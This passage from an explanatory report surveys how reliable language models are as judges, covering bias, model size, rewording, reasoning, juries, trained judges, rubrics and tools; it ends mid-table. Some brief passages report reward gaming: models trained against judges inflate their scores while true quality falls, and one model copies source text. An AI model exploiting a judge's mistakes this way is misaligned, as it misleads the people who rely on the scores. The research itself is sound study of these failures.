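A correlation can't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, since the longer answer is often better. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by padding answers with harmless filler. The bias they measured fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to roughly 0.13 for much stronger models from the Chinese company MiniMax. Position bias fell too, with Qwen3-1.7B changing 32% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers, compared with 12 to 15% for the MiniMax models. Both biases shrink with capability, but they were still present in models released in 2026.

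### More parameters

The 21 models differ in training as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Alibaba's Qwen3 family allows a better comparison because it includes several sizes from one generation. Yang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on four sets of judging tasks.

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge in the study |
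|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (419 pairs designed to mislead judges) | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs) | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| PandaLM (894 pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Judge's Verdict (200 answers to technical questions) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

When each model was compared with the next one up, with a correction for the number of comparisons, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters produced a robust gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar it raised accuracy from 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing, to 61.7%. MiniMax's successive releases, from M2 to M2.7, differed by at most 2.2 points per step, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

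Small gains from one model size to the next can add up to a useful one. On LLMBar, the largest Qwen3 model was 6 points more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter one, a difference that tests comparing each size with the next on 419 pairs could easily miss. On PandaLM, accuracy showed no sign of improvement from the smallest model to the largest, although the human ceiling was well above both. Results from other companies' models show that judges can do much better on these tests than any of the Qwen3 models tested.

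A second set of results suggests that size matters more when the judge has a better marking scheme. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, trained a model to write marking schemes and gave the same schemes to two Qwen3 judges. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the judge with 8 billion parameters scored 62.4% and the one with 1.7 billion scored 46.0%. With schemes from a model without this training, they scored 39.7% and 26.2%. The smaller judge with the better schemes therefore scored higher than the larger judge with the ordinary ones.

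Li and colleagues also tested a wider range of sizes. Scores rose from 22.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 61.6% at 4 billion, fell to 59.5% at 8 billion, then rose to 67.6% at 14 billion. Each judge had its own separately trained scheme-writer, so these differences don't come from size alone. As in the study by Yang and colleagues, though, most of the improvement came among the smaller models.

### Asking the same question in other words

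A good judge should also give the same verdict when someone rewords the instruction. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this with 25 judges and 880 items. One instruction asked whether a statement was factually correct, for example, and another asked whether it was accurate. Since judges sometimes contradict themselves even when the prompt is identical, the researchers also repeated each prompt unchanged. They define the cost of rewording as

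agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical prompts,

so a judge that rewording unsettles has a negative score.

By this measure, size did not predict stability among the three Qwen3 models they tested. For judging which of two passages was more relevant to a query, for example, the scores were −0.032, −0.004 and −0.036, from the smallest model to the largest. But the two figures subtracted to get each score show a clear pattern. In each cell of this table, the first number is agreement between identical prompts and the second is agreement between different wordings.

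| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement accurate? | 91.2% / 85.2% | 93.0% / 88.8% | 99.6% / 95.2% |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 90.8% / 87.0% | 96.0% / 93.2% | 99.2% / 95.2% |
| Which response is better? | 82.7% / 76.9% | 91.2% / 86.9% | 99.6% / 95.4% |
| How coherent is the summary, from 1 to 5? | 72.8% / 56.0% | 78.0% / 57.6% | 97.6% / 70.4% |

Both numbers rose with model size on every task. Larger models were more consistent overall, and only the part of the inconsistency that comes from wording showed no trend. Someone who needs the same verdict from two differently worded prompts would therefore still do better with the largest of the three. Formatting probably explains part of the improvement, because the smallest model gave unreadable output for 11% of the "which response is better" prompts and the largest for none.

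Across all the judges, rewording lowered agreement most on the coherence ratings, by about 18 percentage points. A five-point scale gives a judge more chances to change its verdict, usually by a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the drop shrank to about 7 percentage points.

The software around the judge also affected its consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical prompts the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time through a direct connection, but only 68.4% of the time inside an agent program that sent it fifty items at once. The results of a stability test may therefore not hold in the system that uses the judge.

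### Longer reasoning

According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), longer reasoning has made judges significantly more accurate and fairer. The 21-judge study can't confirm this because Norman and colleagues, to keep the comparison even, switched off or limited reasoning in most of the models that have it. The large improvement on *JudgeBench* therefore didn't depend on long reasoning before the verdict.

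Their settings list no such restriction for GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7, which ranked 12th and 17th on MT-Bench but 6th and 5th on *JudgeBench*. This would make sense if reasoning helped a judge find the right answer but did little to help it predict people's preferences. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 also rose from 15th to 7th, without extended reasoning.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (October 2026) compared low and medium reasoning effort in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Ten models judged 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to very hard questions. The 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort had an average accuracy of 96.5%. Changing the effort altered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

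The judges' task was easy and left little for longer reasoning to work out, because the prompt gave them the correct answer and they only had to decide whether Gemini's answer matched it. The study also never tested the judges with reasoning turned off or set to high effort.

The 96.5% figure also depends heavily on how Vaugrante and Hagendorff made the labels. When at least 90% of the 60 designs gave the same verdict, they took that verdict as correct. This rule covered 553 of the 600 answers, including 429 on which all the designs agreed. It guarantees an average accuracy of at least 90% on these answers, even if the judges share a mistake. The comparison of reasoning levels is more trustworthy, because the difference was still only 0.3 points on the 47 answers labelled by hand. Changing the reasoning level changed 13.5% of the verdicts on those 47 answers but did not make the judges more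 accurate.

Judges with similar accuracy made very different kinds of mistake. With every prompt, at least 96.6% of the errors by Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash were wrong answers that it accepted. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this may be a form of self-preference, since another Gemini model had written the answers. But that model had written all of them, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash favours answers from related models or is lenient whichever model wrote the answer.

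### Repeating the verdict

Repeated judging has a clearer limit than longer reasoning. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had models write 128 solutions to each problem and then score their own solutions many times. For each pair of one right and one wrong solution, let p be the probability that the wrong one's average score is at least as high as the right one's. This error rate has two parts:

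p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the judge ranks the wrong solution first half of the time, each part is 0.25 and the judge is inconsistent. If it does so 95% of the time, the squared bias is about 0.90 and the variance about 0.05, so the judge is consistently wrong.

Averaging more scores pushes p towards 0 or 1, as the majority votes described earlier do. When the right solution has the higher expected score, p falls towards 0 and both parts of the error disappear, which is why the measured bias also falls at first. When the wrong solution has the higher expected score, p rises towards 1 and only the bias remains.

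Buvanesh and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on mathematics, programming and puzzles. Going from 10 to 20 rounds of scoring reduced variance by 19 to 28% but changed squared bias by at most 8%. By then, bias made up 66 to 87% of the error. On average, the models' accuracy in picking a solution levelled off 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 128.

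They also ran one test on a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made eight attempts at each of a set of computer tasks. The variance again kept falling while the bias levelled off, and the model's choices stayed about 9 points below perfect selection. However, Gemini compared summaries of the attempts, so it may sometimes have lacked the information it needed. The evidence for a lasting bias is therefore good for small models but much weaker for leading ones.

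Better selection would substantially improve even the newest models' results. On a later version of the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 13.0 percentage points more tasks with five attempts than with one, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved 20.9 points more. To benefit from the extra attempts, users need a way to tell which one succeeded.

One mathematics problem shows how a bias can persist when a model scores a solution repeatedly, yet be removed when it scores several solutions together. The task was to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfied certain equations. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions, 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576 because the model had assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. When the model scored one of these wrong solutions alone, it awarded 10 points in 19 of 20 runs. When it scored the same solution in random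 groups of four, it awarded 1 or 2 points in 17 of 20 runs. In one of these groups, the model compared the wrong answer with another solution's answer of 1/576 and found the false assumption.

Averaging any number of separate scores would not have corrected this error, and neither would a majority vote among the 128 solutions. But comparison doesn't always help. On the programming problems, groups of eight produced more bias than smaller groups, possibly because the model had too much to compare at once.

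### Choosing from more answers

If the judge is biased, generating more answers for it to choose from can make the final choice worse. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses this with a solvable mathematical model. In the model, a generator proposes k numerical answers, a judge gives higher scores to answers closer to its own target, and a selection rule favours the highest-scoring answers.

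Suppose the true answer is 1, the proposals are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge mistakenly picks the proposal closest to 2. With one proposal, the expected squared error is 2. With four, the judge's choice is on average close to 1, and the expected squared error falls to about 0.5. With thousands, there is nearly always a proposal very close to 2, so the error rises to about 1. The best number of proposals is therefore finite. If the judge picked the proposal closest to 1, more proposals would always help.

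Halder and Pehlevan show that selecting answers by score helps when higher scores go with smaller errors, but can make results worse when answers with unusually high or low scores tend to have larger errors. In that case, a rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer can do better than always taking the top one. They found the same pattern when Llama-3-8B solved school mathematics problems and Mistral-7B judged the solutions, although both are small, old models. Their analysis offers one explanation for the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed with a fixed reward model.

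Even with a nearly perfect judge, generating more answers brings quickly diminishing returns. Halder and Pehlevan found that the error, which here covers the reasoning as well as the final answer, falls as a power of the number of answers. The exponent was 0.187 for Llama-3-8B, so halving the error would take about 40 times as many answers. For the smaller DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the exponent was 0.063, so halving it would take about 60,000 times as many.

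### Juries and debates

Asking several judges should help if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested juries made up of repeated runs of one model and measured the correlation between the runs' errors. On LLMBar, it was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and above 0.94 for the Qwen3 models. With a correlation of 0.7, their formula predicts that the five judges in the example would be right only about 81% of the time, hardly better than one judge. The juries they tested performed much as the formula predicted. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

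Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. But mixing models can help when their biases point in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also asked their judges to rate how positive or toxic sentences were. Some models tended to rate too high and others too low, and averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35 to 37%.

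Buvanesh and colleagues compared a model judging its own solutions with outside judges, and found that a more capable judge helped more than one from a different family. All the solutions came from Qwen3.5-4B, so a general preference for its own work could not affect how it ranked them. Replacing it with the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge still raised the accuracy of the chosen programming solutions from 57.0% to 71.6%. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family, also reduced the bias. Google's small Gemma-4-E4B was about as biased as Qwen3.5-4B on these problems, although the two models disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs.

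The largest changes in the study by Yang and colleagues came from debate, in which two judges exchanged arguments for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points from the first round to the final verdict, reaching 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone had scored 90.0%, so the debate may have done little more than lead the weaker judge to adopt the stronger one's view. Pairs of similar strength gained at most 5 points. Even these gains are uncertain, because the program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened. Some of the improvement could therefore come from judges following the required format more often in later rounds.

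## What new training, tools and architectures could add

Juries and debates use judge models as they are. Developers can also train the same kind of network specifically to judge, or build a system around it that supplies marking schemes, documents or the results of running code. LeCun would go further and replace the network with one of a different design.

### Training a judge to reason before its verdict

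Small language models judge more accurately when they write out their reasoning first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench by 10.5 percentage points and multiplied computation by 1.8. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and multiplied computation by about 8.

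Reinforcement learning can make this reasoning more useful, but it needs a reward that a program can calculate. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, provided one by making pairs of answers in which they already knew which was better. They used 17,000 real requests to chatbots and 5,000 mathematics problems. For a mathematics problem, the worse answer was one that missed the known result. For a chat request, a language model wrote an altered version of the request, and its answer to that version served as the worse answer. If someone had asked for a packing list for a week in Norway, the worse answer might be a good list for a weekend in Spain.

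Training then repeats three steps:

1. The judge receives a request and two answers, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. It does this several times for the same pair.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it named the better answer and 0 if it didn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

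Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model judge the same pair several times, then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of eight attempts name the right winner, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight attempts give the same verdict, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. Nobody grades the reasoning, but training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to come before a right verdict. The trained judges listed criteria, worked out their own reference answers and rechecked the candidates.

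| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | The same model after J1 training |
|---|---|---|
| *JudgeBench*, right in both orders | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| PPE, pairs with an objectively correct answer | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.9% | 66.3% |

A judge that guessed would be right in both orders 25% of the time, so the *JudgeBench* scores here can't be compared with the agreement rates in the previous section. The gain on RewardBench may be slightly overstated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to report. Training made almost no difference on human preferences. This makes sense, because the chat pairs taught the judge to notice answers to the wrong question, which has little to do with people's taste.

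The trained 70-billion-parameter judge still changed its verdict on 20.6% of the *JudgeBench* pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, rewarding it only when its verdicts were right in both orders reduced such changes from 27.7% to 26.0%. Training the small model to score each answer separately, so that order could not affect the scores, worked better. It ranked 57.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 45.4% for the best version that saw both answers together, and gave equal scores on only 8%.

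A model can also achieve these gains without being trained to judge. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with general training in reasoning, scored 68.9% on *JudgeBench*. *JudgePanel* (2026) lists three related judges, JudgeLRM, Think-J and CompassJudger-2, and notes that J1's code and trained models are not public, which makes J1's results hard to replicate. In October, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reported 88.3% on *JudgeBench* for a trained judge with 26 billion parameters, though possibly under an easier scoring rule than J1's. A limit of 4,096 tokens lowered this score to 83.7% because some outputs ended before reaching a verdict.

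### Using trained judges to train other models

Developers often want a better judge so they can train other models with it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the usual two stages, in which developers first train a model to reason and score answers, then use its scores as the reward for a second model. But a judge that does better on a fixed test may do worse in the second stage.

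In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge short stories. They used reinforcement learning to train some to reason before giving a verdict, and trained others to give the verdict immediately. The reasoning judges matched the reference labels more often at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered immediately produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

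A larger judge model supplied both the reference labels and the final ratings of the stories. Like the judges that did better, it answered without reasoning first and was trained by the same method, so it may have had similar preferences. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. The result is therefore better evidence that accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts a judge's value in training than that reasoning makes a judge worse for training.

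*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that as training continued, the ordinary judges' scores for the model rose while a stronger reference judge's scores fell, the same pattern Gao and colleagues had seen with reward models. Giving the judges marking schemes did not solve the problem. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports a more visible failure, in which the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% when the target language was English. The model often copied the Indian-language source text instead.

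*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes training judges for calibration as well as accuracy, and keeping them calibrated as the model they score changes during training. Such a judge could give an unfamiliar kind of answer a middling reward, so the model would gain less reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

### One rule or fifty-seven

A judge often has to apply many rules at once, and the length of the list can change its verdict. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this at Princeton in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using six judge models and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The judges checked 500 exchanges between users and chatbots against one rule at a time, and separately against the whole list.

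In one exchange, a parent asked a chatbot whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57 rules.

If breaking one rule counts as breaking the list, the two methods should agree. The judges contradicted themselves on roughly 10 to 30% of the exchanges when the list had two rules, and on 40 to 80% when it had all 57.

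Some of this increase could come from false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation in 2% of single-rule checks, and these errors are independent. It would then raise at least one false alarm on about 4% of innocent exchanges with two rules, and on 68% with 57 rules (1 − 0.98^57). If the judge correctly cleared one of these exchanges when reading the whole list, Liao and colleagues would count it as inconsistent. They had no reference labels, so their results don't show which verdict was right.

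But false alarms can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also had the judges give a verdict on every rule while looking at the full list. For 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, the judges reported violations at a significantly different rate than when they saw the rule alone, and the rate was nearly always lower. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as "Be creative", but some were on rules that OpenAI gives the highest authority, including one about preventing imminent harm.

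Reading rules together is sometimes reasonable. On the study's project page, Liao and colleagues describe a chatbot that told a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this broke the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but when shown all 57 rules, it described the advice as encouraging safe behaviour. A human judge might also weigh one rule against another here. Liao and colleagues object that the model weighs the rules silently, so people who wrote a rule as absolute may not learn that the model treats it as flexible.

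Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three models more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better. Researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to reward Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, when its verdict on the whole list of rules matched the one implied by its separate checks. On new exchanges, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model also went through the rules in more depth, writing about 2,200 tokens of reasoning on each list, up from 1,600. But if the separate checks were already too strict, this training made the judge too strict as well.

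The third remedy was to rewrite the rules without changing the judge. One program looked for exchanges on which the rules were ambiguous, and another revised the rules to settle them. The two best revisions removed the inconsistency on 17.8% and 21.4% of new exchanges and introduced it on 4%. Both added statements about which rules take priority and where exceptions apply. Some of the inconsistency therefore came from the original rules, which had left these points to the judge.

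### Who writes the marking scheme

A marking scheme, which researchers usually call a rubric, is one of the easiest additions to a judge, and a model can write its own. In the baseline procedure in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge reads the request and writes a rubric before it sees the candidate answers. It identifies the task and its constraints, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and then writes four to seven questions that someone could check one at a time.

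*RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics written by the judge models themselves with rubrics written by humans. The models' own rubrics raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 19 for a DeepSeek model, but even the best results stayed below 60%. With human-written rubrics, accuracy reached about 85%. The difference was largest on safety questions, where judges scored 25 to 30% with their own rubrics and over 90% with human ones that specified when a chatbot should refuse.

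So these judges could apply good criteria much better than they could choose them. That is encouraging for a school with an experienced examiner to write the rubric. However, the 85% measures a person and a model working together. *RubricRAG* (2026) tried to reduce the human work by retrieving rubrics for similar questions and showing them to the model as examples. The resulting rubrics were better than those from the other automatic methods it tested, but not as good as rubrics written by people.

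Rubrics don't replace reasoning on questions that require working something out. On those questions in RewardBench, Jayarao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 96.1% with reasoning and 78.5% with a rubric. The model did better with a rubric on the safety questions, scoring 95.3% compared with 87.7% with reasoning.

A judge can also appear to apply a rubric without doing so. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the text of rubrics, without the answers, and these predicted judges' verdicts to some extent. This isn't necessarily a fault, since most answers fail a demanding criterion and pass an easy one. But when the researchers reversed the answer or the criterion, which should have changed the verdict, it often stayed the same.

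Other procedural changes are cheap too. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. The best setup was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced model, with several of the methods combined. It agreed with the labels 71.0% of the time, slightly more than the best setup with a leading model, and cost about a fifteenth as much. The judges' largest bias was a preference for headings and bullet points over plain prose, which was much stronger than position bias.

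### Running code and looking things up

A judge that can run code can calculate what it would otherwise have to estimate. In an example from *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a user wanted a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B wrote out a tally and got 23 Os for answer A and 20 for answer B, but chose B, partly because B supposedly had more. After training with a code tool, the same model wrote a short program, which found 58 Os in A and 60 in B. The program also found lower-case letters in B, so the model correctly chose A.

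The tool alone did not produce this improvement. The table shows accuracy at choosing between two answers.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | With the code tool | With the tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, objectively correct answers | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| IFBench, following instructions | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| *JudgeBench* | 67.5% | 65.9% | 72.0% |

The training resembles J1's, except that the judge can write a program, read the output and continue reasoning, with up to three runs per verdict. A correct verdict earns the full reward only if the code runs without errors and the output has the required format; otherwise it earns a tenth. For general chat and safety questions, the judge earns the full reward only if it doesn't run code, which discourages pointless programs.

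Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data without access to code. It did worse on reasoning and instructions than the judge with code, but slightly better on chat and safety. A stronger model may need less training to use the tool, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 3 points on PPE just from having it. But Gemini also lost about 3 points on RewardBench, so access to code can distract stronger models as well.

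*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a similar pattern with a wider set of checks, which helped most with difficult code, somewhat with long factual answers, and inconsistently with advanced mathematics. A judge can use a search engine to find out whether a court ruling exists, as Anna did by looking up each reference, but searching helps less in deciding whether an essay uses the ruling well.

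### Why more judges stop helping

Another way to build a system is to average several judges' scores. Suppose each of n judges makes an error with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but r does not. With r = 0.6 the results are:

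| Judges | Variance of the average | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² |
| 2 | 0.80 s² | 0.50 s² |
| 5 | 0.68 s² | 0.20 s² |
| 10 | 0.64 s² | 0.10 s² |
| 100 | 0.604 s² | 0.01 s² |

Adding a second judge achieves half of the possible reduction in variance. Even an unlimited panel leaves 60% of a single judge's variance, so the typical error is only about 23% smaller. Any bias the judges share also remains.

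The same formula gives a panel's number of effective votes, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], which is how many independent judges would do as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference labels were the majority verdicts of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

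The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7%, well below its best member's 84.2%, because weaker judges could outvote the strongest. When all nine models agreed on the first set, they were still wrong 9% of the time. In about half of the mistakes that all nine made, they wrongly reported a contradiction, so the models may all apply a broader definition of contradiction than the people who wrote the labels.

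A panel can be useful even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which reduced the 21 votes to about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still did better than any single member. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

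### Consistency without reference labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that compares a judge's verdicts only with each other. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. One measure is the share of pairs on which the two orders give conflicting verdicts. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking. For instance, no ranking fits if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

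Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of thirteen models. When it judged each pair of answers in both orders, its two verdicts conflicted on 7% of pairs if the answers came from models of different strengths, and on 25% if they all came from one model. On these harder pairs, an average of 4.1 verdicts per question would have had to change to fit a ranking. At least 3.75 of those changes (25% of 15 pairs) were due to conflicts between the two orders, so circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, were rare.

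Feng and colleagues used SAGE to compare several ways of improving a judge:

- Writing a rubric once for each question and using it for every pair reduced conflicts between the two orders by 16%. They conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria depending on which two answers they see.
- Panels of three models were slightly more consistent than their best member. On the harder pairs, conflicts fell from 25.0% to 24.5% for a strong panel and from 41.5% to 40.0% for a weaker one. Debates usually made matters worse.
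- Deeper reasoning brought a small improvement in GPT-OSS-120B.
- Special training helped five of the six judges tested. The exception was the smaller version of JudgeLRM, which became less consistent than the model it started from.

Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 of the questions. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that human labels are not a reliable gold standard. However, a different student judged each ordering of a pair, so these figures measure disagreement between people, while the models' figures measure how often a model disagrees with itself. We therefore can't conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 25%, is more consistent than a person.

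SAGE can't replace reference labels, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score, and so would one that calls every pair a tie. Among the thirteen real models, however, the less consistent ones made more errors on labelled questions, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. The test is useful for comparing ordinary judges without labels, but it would probably stop working if developers trained judges to do well on it.

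### Different network designs

LeCun, who objects to models that write one token after another, proposed an alternative in 2022. Its central part is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. An encoder turns an observation, such as a few seconds of video, into a list of numbers. A predictor takes these numbers and a possible action and estimates the numbers for the situation that would follow. Another part of the system scores the predicted outcomes, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted outcomes score best. Because the predictor can leave out some details, it can learn that a pushed glass will fall without predicting the shape of each splash.

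This design addresses the critics' complaints about grounding and causality. It could help a judge assess instructions for putting up a shelf by predicting what would happen to someone who followed them. It seems less useful for grading a proof, where everything the judge needs is on the page. Norman, Yang, Feng and their colleagues compared only language models as judges, so their results don't show how well a world model would judge.

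LeCun also favours energy-based models, which give a question and a complete answer a single number, called the energy, that is lower when the two fit together better. The system searches for the answer with the lowest energy, so it can drop a bad candidate instead of continuing from an early mistake. It could also decline to answer if every candidate had a high energy, which would address the complaint that a language model must always produce something.

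Reward models already judge in roughly this way, if the energy is taken as the reward with its sign reversed. The usual training method, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(E(A) − E(B))).

Training on pairs teaches a model which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough. If A has an energy of 1 and B has an energy of 3, A wins with probability 0.88, and energies of 101 and 103 give the same probability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* makes the related criticism that such scores are meaningful only within one prompt. Reward models of this type therefore cannot use a fixed threshold to decide when to abstain.

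In Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison on PPE, a DeepSeek reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 67.5%, while a DeepSeek judge of the same size that wrote out its reasoning scored 62.2%. Scoring whole answers can evidently compete with written verdicts, but the reward model was still wrong on about a third of the pairs. These reward models are language models with a different output, so the comparison tests the scoring method and not a new kind of network.

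In latent reasoning, a model does its intermediate work in its activations instead of writing it out. A recurrent, or looped, model does this by passing its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. With 20 layers and ten passes, a calculation can have 200 steps in sequence. The extra steps address the limit on what a transformer of fixed depth can compute at once, although written reasoning already gets round that limit. Latent reasoning may be faster, but people can't read it to check for mistakes. The study of looped models described earlier found that their early internal states could help separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. This is promising for a judge assessing its own answers, but it isn't a test of verdicts on other models' work.

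Another proposal is to give models lasting memory. Park (2026), in *Position*, compares the way language models learn with human implicit memory, which builds habits and skills through repetition. People also have explicit memory, which depends on a brain region called the hippocampus and can store an event after one exposure. Park argues that metacognition, long-term planning and symbolic reasoning depend on explicit memory, so models will need something like it. He compares a model multiplying 17 by 6 to someone working an abacus by rule without understanding the numbers.

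An abacus still gives the right product, so the comparison is about understanding more than accuracy. For a judge, the practical case for memory is stronger. An examiner who learns in the morning that a ruling was overturned can apply this to every script in the afternoon. A judge model that starts each script afresh has to find out again, unless someone puts the correction in its prompt. In SAGE, judges became more consistent when they reused one written rubric, which is indirect evidence that keeping something fixed between verdicts helps. Park's case rests on neuroscience rather than tests of judges. A memory that stored a judge's past verdicts could also preserve its mistakes.

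### Whether a reliable system would refute the critics

If a language model with a search engine and a code tool turned out to be a very reliable judge, the critics could reply that the tools did the judging, and that the need for them proves their point. The letter with the 40 Os gives this reply some support. Without the tool, Qwen3-8B wrote something that looked like a count and then treated 20 as more than 23, which is a good example of producing plausible text instead of evaluating.

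But the language model, not the code tool, had to turn the user's request into two checks, write a program for them and use the results to pick a winner. The untrained model hardly benefited from the same tool. Most of the improvement came from training the model, without any change to its architecture.

A reliable system would show that training and tools can make a language model's verdicts trustworthy. It could still be true that a model has checked nothing when it only continues a text, and people who add tools to judges mostly accept that already. The critics' claims about beliefs and stakes would also be unaffected, because they aren't about accuracy.

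The critics' point is stronger where no tool can settle the question. On safety, the judges in *RubricBench* were reliable only when people had written down what to look for, so much of the judgement was still human. But J1 improved by more than 11 points on *JudgeBench* without tools, human-written rubrics or a new architecture. It should not have improved so much if it had only learned to recognise the artificial bad answers in its training data, because the wrong answers in *JudgeBench* were GPT-4o's own attempts at hard questions.

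## Which evidence would separate a fundamental limit from a fixable one

Trained judges such as J1 have improved a lot, but a critic can still expect the improvement to stop well short of reliable judgement. Critics and optimists can both explain the errors judge models make today, so researchers need tests on which the two sides predict different results.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose four kinds of test, but they don't describe particular experiments or say what result would change their minds. Their claim that a process is missing is also compatible with any error rate. The middle column of this table therefore gives the predictions of a stronger claim, that the missing process causes errors that no scaling, training or tools will remove.

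| What researchers would test | If the limit is fundamental | If the errors are fixable |
|---|---|---|
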